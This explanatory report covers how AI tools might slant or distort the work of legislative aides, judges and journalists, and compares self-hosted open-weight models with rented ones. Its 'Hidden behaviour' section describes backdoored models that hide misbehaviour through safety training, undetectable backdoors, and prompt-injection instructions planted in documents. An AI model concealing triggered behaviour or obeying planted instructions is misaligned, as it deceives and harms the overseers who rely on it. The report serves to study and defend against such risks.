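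For some tasks, hiding the company's name is easier. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to choose the best of several answers to a question. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them as the work of different models. The agents' choices depended partly on the labels, and this bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to read only the questions and answers. An aide could replace a vendor's name with "Company A" before asking for a critique of its testimony, as long as the text doesn't identify the company in other ways. This won't work for background research, because the model needs the name to find information about the company.

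## Experiments on whether slanted answers change users' judgments

A tool that favors its own maker does harm mainly if it influences staff, for example by changing the questions they write for a hearing. Experiments suggest that slanted answers do influence many people, but most of these experiments gave members of the public a few minutes with models that the researchers had deliberately slanted.

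Suppose a congressional aide uses a slanted model to prepare a hearing on an AI company. The model might persuade her that the company's safety record is sound. It might omit a cancelled safety test from a summary, so that she never learns of it. Or she might over-rely on the model and accept an error in a draft that she would have avoided working alone. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than omission.

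| Effect | Experiments on the public | Experiments on professionals and students |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Many, several with a planted slant | None known with a planted slant |
| Omission | Few | None known in courts, legislatures or newsrooms |
| Over-reliance | Several | Doctors and law students, with some wrong advice |

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

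People using the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much posts ordinarily differ.

The participants' own opinions moved less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The larger effect on writing may matter more for an overseer, because questions at hearings, judgments and articles affect people through their wording, whatever their writers privately believe.

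Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the slant still affected people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose own view matched the suggestions called them unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view the suggestions contradicted.

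Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with a study of 2,582 participants, described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In their first experiment, an assistant that favoured standardised tests in schools moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggestions, so a tool's slant may still influence an aide who rejects every sentence it offers.

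For the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of the unaided group did not. How long the change lasts is unknown.

### Slanted advice and decisions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to a legislature's work. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing a city budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. The researchers gave each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without telling them.

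After talking to the conservative version, Democrats moved about 8 per cent of the money from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved about 8 per cent the other way. On a $10 million budget, each shift would be more than $800,000.

The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative version focused on protecting citizens and honouring veterans, and the liberal one on fairness and vulnerable residents. An aide checking for manipulative language would have found nothing unusual in either.

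Slanted answers may also persuade people more through evidence than through emotion. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that chatbots that presented evidence changed people's minds more than those that told stories or stirred up anger. Judges and reporters who rely on evidence would have little protection against a model that selects which evidence they see.

Staff can encounter slanted AI answers in search results without opening a chatbot. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw a slanted AI summary among their search results with people who saw none. On four public debates, the attitudes and policy support of those who saw a summary moved towards its position. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page.

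AI advice can also improve judgment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision. On average, advice from sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, moved people away from their initial leanings, because it was informative enough to outweigh the flattery. Most experts surveyed had expected the opposite. An aide might therefore lose more by avoiding AI than by using a mildly slanted model. But the study tested flattery of the user, and a model slanted towards its maker would push every user in the same direction.

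### Facts that a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to challenge than slanted claims because readers never see the missing fact. Most research on omission examines the summaries rather than their effect on readers. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, cites a finding that AI summaries of scientific studies often overstate a study's conclusions by leaving out details that limit its scope. It also cites evidence that AI-written text can change what people buy. Nobody appears to have given legislative staff a summary with a missing fact and measured how the omission affected their questions or recommendations.

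A second model is a poor safeguard against omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a model to check AI-written clinical notes against versions without errors. The checkers distinguished notes with added or altered information from the clean versions 79 to 94 per cent of the time, but did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when information was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Committee evidence differs from clinical notes, but a clerk who asks another chatbot whether a summary is complete should not put much trust in a positive answer.

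Reading a sample of the originals is more likely to reveal omissions if they are widespread. Suppose a committee receives 200 submissions and the summary omits the main point of ten of them. A clerk who reads 20 submissions at random has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the summary omits the main point of only one submission, the chance falls to 10 per cent. A model biased towards its maker might distort only the few submissions about that company, so the clerk should read all of those.

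### Over-reliance among trained people

People often change their judgments when an AI model disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI model's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 per cent of the cases where the model disagreed and almost never when it agreed.

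Expertise protects users only partly against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A commercial model that is accurate on every subject except its maker could build trust in the same way.

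Doctors also made mistakes when they could choose whether to consult the AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent used it. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with the version without them.

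Law students reviewed court cases better with an AI tool whose recommendations were easy to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 students review debt cases in which the creditor wanted to win by default because the debtor had not responded. For each legal requirement, the AI gave a recommendation and quoted the passage of the court file that supported it. Students with the tool were about five percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

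The students knew what to look for because they had a checklist of requirements, whereas a reader of a general summary has none and may not realise that anything is missing.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment on judges, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of access to an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use. The researchers built JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and did not deliberately slant its answers. In a district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the training, courts resolved about 6 per cent more cases a year. Appeals per case did not rise. The researchers found little sign that the tool made the judges' written opinions more biased on gender or religion.

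Some judges nevertheless gave the model considerable influence. About a fifth of their prompts asked it to do substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input. JudgeGPT also had a hidden system prompt that judges could not edit. The prompt was benign, but a slanted one would have reached every judge who used the tool.

Training made judges more likely to use JudgeGPT to summarise and improve text, and less likely to ask it open-ended legal questions. This is a sensible way to avoid invented precedents, but it does less to guard against omissions in summaries.

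The evidence on journalists is weaker. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied student and professional journalists who made short news videos from AI drafts. Editors attributed 11 of 15 major problems to the AI, and both students and professionals let its errors through. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it does not show that the tool made the journalism worse overall.

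### Warnings, labels and training

Telling staff that a tool may be slanted may not protect them from its influence. Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither warning reduced the effect. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54 per cent of those who talked to a slanted model noticed the slant, but it seemed to influence them as much as it did the others. That comparison is weak, because the sample was small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed.

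Labels also appear to do little to reduce AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) states its finding in its title. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment on about 1,500 Americans, some of whom were told that AI had written the policy message they were reading.

Other warnings have worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people picked up less of an AI system's bias after being warned that it makes mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment on 2,144 Americans, the strongest warning linked OpenAI's Sam Altman to the party the participant opposed and made ChatGPT 28 per cent less persuasive. But ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions about the economy, so the warning made people less willing to accept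 accurate information. Overseers want their staff to distrust only a tool's slanted answers, and a general warning can't identify those answers.

Knowing more about AI may help a little. Fisher and colleagues found a weaker effect in some comparisons among people who said they knew more about AI than most. But planted errors still lowered the doctors' scores despite their 20-hour course.

### Checking sources, colleagues and opponents

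Professionals have protections that participants in an online experiment lack. They can check sources, consult colleagues and expect opponents to point out their mistakes. But each of these protections works better against plain errors than against slant.

Lawyers have a duty to check their citations, yet many have filed invented ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving AI hallucinations, which are fabricated or false statements. According to PYMNTS, two US judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. Somebody eventually caught every incident in the database, and anyone can find out that a case is invented by looking it up. Looking up citations would not reveal a slant if a model cited only real cases that favour one side.

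Lack of time also limits how much checking an overloaded court can do. Staff at the Los Angeles court where Worledge and colleagues did their research spend about four minutes on each debt case, which averages 55 pages. The court rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, although the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. These staff were not using the AI tool.

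Colleagues are most helpful in catching slant when they disagree with each other. Suppose three people review a draft, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a slant, the rate Jakesch and colleagues measured among people who disagreed with the assistant. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If all three share the assistant's view, each has a 10 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one notices falls to 27 per cent. A committee with members of both parties therefore has an advantage over a newsroom where everyone thinks alike, at least on partisan questions, but slant in favour of an AI company may not divide people along party lines.

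In an ordinary trial, each side has a lawyer looking for what the other left out, which is a powerful check. But in debt cases in Los Angeles, only about 6 per cent of defendants respond. Outside the courtroom, the opponent may benefit from an omission. A company will complain if a newspaper accuses it unfairly, but it has no reason to point out that a reporter forgot to ask about a cancelled safety test. If a model is lenient towards its maker, competitors and former employees are more likely than the maker to speak up, provided they know enough about the inquiry.

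*Man and machine* (2026) reviews research in which judges, like other people, showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed, and anchoring, in which the first number or suggestion they see pulls their decision towards it. A model's draft could act as an anchor, though that research did not test AI drafts.

### From experiments to real offices

The planted slants were much stronger than most that audits have measured in commercial products. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86 per cent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. A model that slightly favours its maker would probably change users' judgments less in one sitting.

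The effect could be larger or smaller with longer use. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study exchanged about five messages with the chatbot, whereas an aide may use the same tool every day for years. She might gradually absorb its slant or learn to correct for it. The experiments on slanted writing and budgets used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far less capable than the models on sale in late 2026. Newer models may write more persuasively, but they may also give more accurate advice.

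Legislatures could run their own experiments without waiting for better laboratory studies. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending proposals. A parliament's research service could adapt this method to test AI summaries, using a past inquiry so that no live decision is at risk. Half of the staff would receive a complete AI summary of the evidence, and the other half would receive one that left out a damaging fact about the vendor. All of them could read the original documents and consult colleagues as usual. The service could then count how many in each group wrote a question about that fact.

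## Technical tests of open-weight models as a substitute

A newspaper or parliament that wants to use AI without depending on a vendor can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Nobody can then revoke the copy, alter it from outside or read what staff type into it. The copy still has whatever slant its developer trained into it. It may also be weaker than the best closed models, and somebody has to pay for the machines and the people who run them.

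### What a downloaded copy changes

An institution can test an open-weight model without using the developer's servers. It copies the file of weights, loads it onto its own chips with free software and sends prompts to it over its own network. The US government's testers work this way. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, downloaded a Chinese model from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI noted that Z.ai's API might have given different results, especially on safety tests.

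The reporter with the leaked port contract could also disconnect the machine from the internet. But she would then lose web search, and without it the model has no information about events after its training. If she turns search on, her queries go to a search company. A query that pairs the port authority with the name of one of its directors reveals almost as much as her prompt did.

The institution still needs a licence. Z.ai chose the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so users may do nearly anything with the model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. A developer can't switch off a downloaded model if a user breaches the licence, but it can sue, and a court could hardly keep using a model unlawfully.

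An institution can get the weights of new versions only if the developer chooses to release them. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it worked on security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer could also stop releasing weights altogether, and the institution would be left with an old copy that would slowly become outdated.

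An institution that runs its own model needs continuing expertise as well as a one-off purchase of chips. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, the user takes over access control, logging, monitoring, testing and policy enforcement from the vendor. An institution that does these badly may be less safe than it was with a competent vendor. Its logs can also be obtained with a search warrant or subpoena, so it should set a retention period before any such demand arrives.

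### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones, based on the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

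Other testers have found gaps of four to eight months. They include the research group Epoch AI, which collects its findings in *Open-weight models*, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Tester | Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 |
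| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General capability | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General capability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | 8 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |

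Part of the disagreement comes from whether the test questions are public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which can inflate their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI's scores fit this pattern. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0.

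The company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60 per cent of it uses private tests or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new index also has harder tasks, so the private tests and hidden answers may not explain the whole change. The gap was widest on difficult academic questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37, and on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63 and Kimi 34. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on a test of work in a computer terminal.

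A small court would probably be further behind than the table suggests, because some of the best open models are too large for it to run. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 GB of memory each. The weights of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, would fill 14.

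Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of the lag for a model that would fit on eight such chips. Alibaba's hosted version of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, released in February 2026, scored 146. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so the ten-month lag is approximate, but it is well over twice the four-month average for the best open models.

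### Tests on legal and document work

General indexes include a lot of programming and science, which matter little to most courts. On legal work, the gap between open and closed models varies more. In a test based on tasks from the legal software company Harvey, a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. When Artificial Analysis first ran the test, Claude Fable 5 came first, passing 14.2 per cent of tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 tied for second with Claude Opus 4.8 at 7.5 per cent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. A law office using GLM-5.2 would therefore have done much better only by switching to Fable 5. With any of these models, it would have had to check every answer, since even Fable 5 failed about six tasks in seven.

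Knowledge of national law is harder to predict from an English-language index. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found average scores of 0.804 for closed models and 0.716 for open ones. The best open models, GLM 5.2 and GLM 4.6, rivalled the closed ones. Which open model was used mattered about as much as whether the model was open or closed.

Small models can handle narrow tasks. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested models that run locally, because inspectors who review legal documents often can't send them to an outside company. The models had to decide whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Google's Gemma-4 26B, with no special training for the task, was right 81.2 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help a reporter choose which of a thousand contracts to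 read first, but not to report what any one of them says, because almost one answer in five was wrong.

A model run locally can still refuse requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four models with fewer than 8 billion parameters on material about violence, sex and crime, which a criminal court has to discuss. One version of the prompt began by introducing the user as counsel working for a national supreme court, in wording adapted from prompts that such a court uses. This legal context made refusals more common. A court that runs its own model can at least remove the introduction and try again without interference from a vendor's filter.

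### Which tasks need the strongest model

Much of the work that overseers now give to AI is routine, such as transcribing interviews or sorting mail, and a model from six or even twelve months ago is often good enough for it. Some American judges were already using chatbots in 2025, when the best closed models were weaker than today's best open ones.

Using the strongest model matters more when a task has many steps and the result is hard to check. Examples include tracing payments through thousands of invoices and rerunning a safety test that an AI company says its product passed. The second task resembles the scientific work on which open models did worst. An overseer may also face an opponent with better tools. A company that uses the latest model to prepare testimony could spot weak points in a committee's questions before the committee does.

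A substitute can protect an overseer's independence even if it is much worse than the model it replaces. The editor in the earlier example would lose 40 staff hours a week for 26 weeks if the vendor withdrew its model. Suppose the desk already has an open model running in reserve that would save s hours a week. If the risk of withdrawal is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.10 × 26 × (40 − s) hours. This falls below 60 hours, the extra value of the full story, once s is about 17. A reserve that saves 17 hours a week, less than half of what the rented model saves, is therefore enough for the editor to publish the full story.

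The reserve has to be running before the dispute starts. If the desk needed two months to buy chips and hire someone, it would have no help during those months.

### The dispute over Chinese weights

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and American lawmakers consider this a security problem. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use these models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to equipment from China's Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

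The chairmen warn that Chinese developers answer to Beijing, which wants other countries to depend on Chinese technology, and that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The report also accuses the developers of copying American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies that trained their models on answers extracted from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If American vendors stop this, the open models may fall further behind.

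*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report with 12 recommendations, including building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If that ban were adopted, a newspaper could still use Qwen, but a contractor running AI for a federal court might not be able to.

The three companies the report uses as examples, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, did not immediately reply to Smalley. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that hosting a model in the United States makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China. DoorDash estimated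 that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could switch away from most of the others.

Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and told Smalley that companies would ignore security to save money. Critics had objected to the investigation before it ended. When the chairmen wrote to DoorDash in the summer, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quoted industry experts who called the request politically driven and said it would raise costs for Americans. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, said that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The chairmen had acknowledged in the House Select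 Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that the models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker for an overseer that runs a model on a disconnected machine. A phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, and its equipment is connected to the outside world, but a downloaded model can run without its supplier or an outside connection. The comparison is more apt when it comes to difficulty of removal, since staff build their work around a model wherever it came from. But if Beijing stopped releasing weights, DoorDash could keep using its old copy during the six months it needed to switch, which a customer of a rented model can't do.

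An overseer also has to think about appearances. A company under investigation could dismiss an unwelcome finding, even a correct one, by saying that a Chinese model had helped to write it. Ergo, which Amazon released eleven days after the report, gives American institutions another option, but it adds about three months of lag and is an awkward choice for a committee investigating Amazon.

### Retraining a model to remove its slant

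Anyone with the weights can train a model further, so an institution could in principle remove a slant it dislikes. The best-known attempts used DeepSeek's R1, which censors some topics even in downloaded copies. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. Perplexity had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and used them to build a training set of some 40,000 prompts. It reported that the new version answered questions on these topics and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. Microsoft released its own retrained R1 two months later and said the model answered about 99 per cent of prompts on blocked topics.

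Outside tests only partly confirmed the results. When Can Rager and colleagues searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for forbidden subjects, they found that it had largely lost its censorship. But a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to take up less memory, again gave some of the official Chinese answers. The retraining seems to have suppressed the old behaviour without fully removing it. Many institutions would have to use a compressed copy to save money, so they should test the exact copy they intend to run.

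It is also easier to measure whether a model answers a question than whether it answers fairly. A model that no longer refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square might still play down what happened there. The company that retrains a model chooses which answers count as correct. Perplexity named its version after the year of American independence, and a court in a third country might want to test it for American slant too.

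Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a model to stop favouring its own maker. Choosing a different model would be easier. Finke and Casper found no measurable favouritism in Alibaba's or Meta's models, and both companies offer open-weight versions. A committee investigating an AI company could use a model from a developer with no stake in the inquiry and test it with the name-swapping method described earlier.

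### Hidden behaviour

A slant that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find than one that appears in every conversation. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to behave well except when a certain cue appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the bad behaviour, and one kind of training seemed to teach the models to conceal it better. The experiment did not show that any developer has planted such behaviour in a publicly released model.

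The closest real example is DeepSeek's R1 model. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Either way, a newsroom that asked R1 to build a secure website for Tibetan sources would have faced a higher risk of serious flaws.

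Access to the weights helps investigators. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. An institution that downloads a model is somewhere in between, since it has the weights but usually not the training data, which developers rarely publish. Anthropic also found that a simple measurement of activity inside Hubinger's models almost always showed when they were about to misbehave, but the researchers had made those models themselves and knew what to look for.

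Inspection can't give complete assurance. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in certain simple models so that no practical amount of testing will reveal it. This holds for some of these models even when the inspector has all the weights. The proofs do not directly cover today's language models, but they are a good reason to distrust any certificate that a model has no hidden behaviour.

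An overseer can limit the harm instead. A model on a disconnected machine can't send the documents to anyone, though it can still give a distorted summary. If staff use the model only to read and draft, and check its important statements against the originals, they would prevent the worst leaks and catch some distortions. Giving a model access to email and the internet, so that it can act as an agent, removes much of this protection.

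Agents can also go wrong by following instructions hidden in what they read, and a company could hide such instructions in the documents it hands to a committee. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but less well than the closed American ones.

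### What self-hosting costs

An institution that runs a model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each needs 400 GB of memory for the weights. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, which leaves 240 GB for everything else. One byte per parameter is realistic, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 that way and reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests.

If the software needs 40 GB and each active conversation needs 2 GB, one server can handle 100 conversations at once. If 5 per cent of users are active at the busiest moment, 500 users need one server and 5,000 need three. Each institution should also buy a spare, because a single broken server could otherwise stop its work or slow it badly.

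The estimates below assume a server costs $350,000 and lasts four years, power and cooling cost $20,000 per server a year, and an engineer costs $200,000 a year including benefits. These are round, illustrative figures, and an institution would need its own quotes. The licence price is $15 per user per month, OpenAI's usual fee for US government customers.

| Yearly cost | 500 users | 5,000 users |
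|---|---|---|
| Servers, including a spare | $175,000 (2 servers) | $350,000 (4 servers) |
| Power and cooling | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Engineers | $400,000 (2 people) | $600,000 (3 people) |
| Total for self-hosting | $615,000 | $1,030,000 |
| Self-hosting, per user | $1,230 | $206 |
| Licences for a rented model | $90,000 | $900,000 |

For 500 users, self-hosting costs almost seven times as much as the licences. Cheaper chips would not change this, because the two engineers alone cost more than four times as much as the licences. For 5,000 users, the two options cost about the same. The licence fee excludes usage charges. Self-hosting would be cheaper for the larger institution if those charges exceeded about $2 per user per month, and for the smaller one if they exceeded $87. If servers cost twice as much as assumed, self-hosting would cost $790,000 for 500 users and $1.38 million for 5,000.

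Self-hosting also suits large investigations because the bill doesn't grow with the number of pages and no usage limit would stop the work halfway. At 500 tokens a page, 100,000 pages of a company's emails come to 50 million tokens, which a server reading 5,000 tokens a second would process in under three hours.

A local newspaper would do better with a smaller model. Gemma-4 26B takes up 26 GB at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single 80 GB chip. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 13 open models on Thai law, including one with 120 billion parameters, using a machine with four such chips. One technician could look after such a machine alongside other work. The newspaper could reserve the machine for leaked documents and sensitive drafts, and rent a stronger model for material that is already public.

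Renting an open model from a cloud company avoids the cost of servers but makes the customer depend on a supplier again. Unlike users of closed models, however, the customer can switch to another host or to its own machines without having to get used to a new model.

### Isolated deployment on the same points

An isolated deployment of a closed model also keeps prompts from the vendor and prevents sudden changes, as evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon indicated.

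| Point | Self-hosted open-weight model | Isolated closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | About three to eight months behind; more on a single server | The vendor's best, if the vendor agrees to supply it |
| Right to keep the copy | Depends on a public licence, often permissive | Depends on a negotiated contract, which may require deletion |
| New versions | From any developer that releases weights | From one vendor |
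| Removing a slant | The institution can retrain the model | The institution has to ask the vendor |
| Looking for hidden behaviour | Outside experts can examine the weights | The institution can usually test only the answers |
| Cost | Servers and staff | Servers and staff, plus the vendor's price |

The closed model's main advantage is capability. It also comes from a company that the customer knows and can sue, whereas a court that found hidden behaviour in a model from Beijing would have little chance of a remedy. But vendors guard their weights because a stolen copy would be very valuable to a competitor. They have reason to refuse customers that can't protect the weights or that buy too little to be worth the trouble. A regional court has far less to spend than the Pentagon, so it probably couldn't get an isolated copy, but it can download GLM-5.3 Flash today without permission.

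## Self-hosted and sovereign systems in use

A few courts run AI models on their own machines. One of the best documented is Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks and hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year. In 2025 it introduced ChatTF, an in-house alternative to ChatGPT, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*.

### A supreme court with its own chatbot

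ChatTF's menu shows open-weight models in green and commercial ones, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, in grey. Staff may include confidential material in prompts to the green models because those prompts stay inside the court, while prompts to the grey models leave it. In *Künstliche Intelligenz am Bundesgericht*, Brunner (2025), the court's head of IT, tells staff to prefer the open models and to remove personal and confidential information before using a commercial one. ChatTF helps by replacing sensitive details in the prompt and restoring them in the answer.

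Removing names may not be enough to conceal which case a query is about. A clerk who asks ChatGPT about a dispute between two cantons over a dam has probably identified the case. The rule covers such queries, but the clerk has to recognize that the details are identifying.

The court has changed its models as better ones came out. *NLP am Bundesgericht auch im Bereich der Anonymisierung* (Brunner, June 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 3 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (Brunner, 2026) lists Llama 3.3 and a Swiss model, Apertus. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so the court was using a model well over a year old. The model's age matters less for the work the court recommends, such as translating, summarising and rewording text. Staff must complete training before they use ChatTF, and the court's rules include "No Drafting!"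 because it fears losing the public's trust.

Since 2021 the court has also used AI to check that it has removed names and other identifying details from judgments before publishing them. It bought two specialised processors for this, because data protection ruled out renting computing power from companies such as Google or Amazon. According to SocietyByte's *How AI is revolutionising work at the Federal Supreme Court* (2024), researchers at a Swiss university trained a model on the court's past judgments for the court's use alone. Brunner, in *Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen*, reports that an earlier version found 83.76 per cent of the details it should have, while a model trained on Swiss legal text found 92.26 per cent and so missed less than half as many. A person still has to look for the rest.

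Those figures do not measure the quality of ChatTF's answers. The court gauges quality by asking users to click a thumbs-up when an answer is correct. This is weak evidence because users may not notice when an answer leaves something out.

The court spent almost 115 million Swiss francs in 2024. Just under 7 per cent of that, about 8 million francs, went on IT of all kinds, not only AI. A large court can evidently afford to run its own chatbot, but a small one with no IT department would find it harder.

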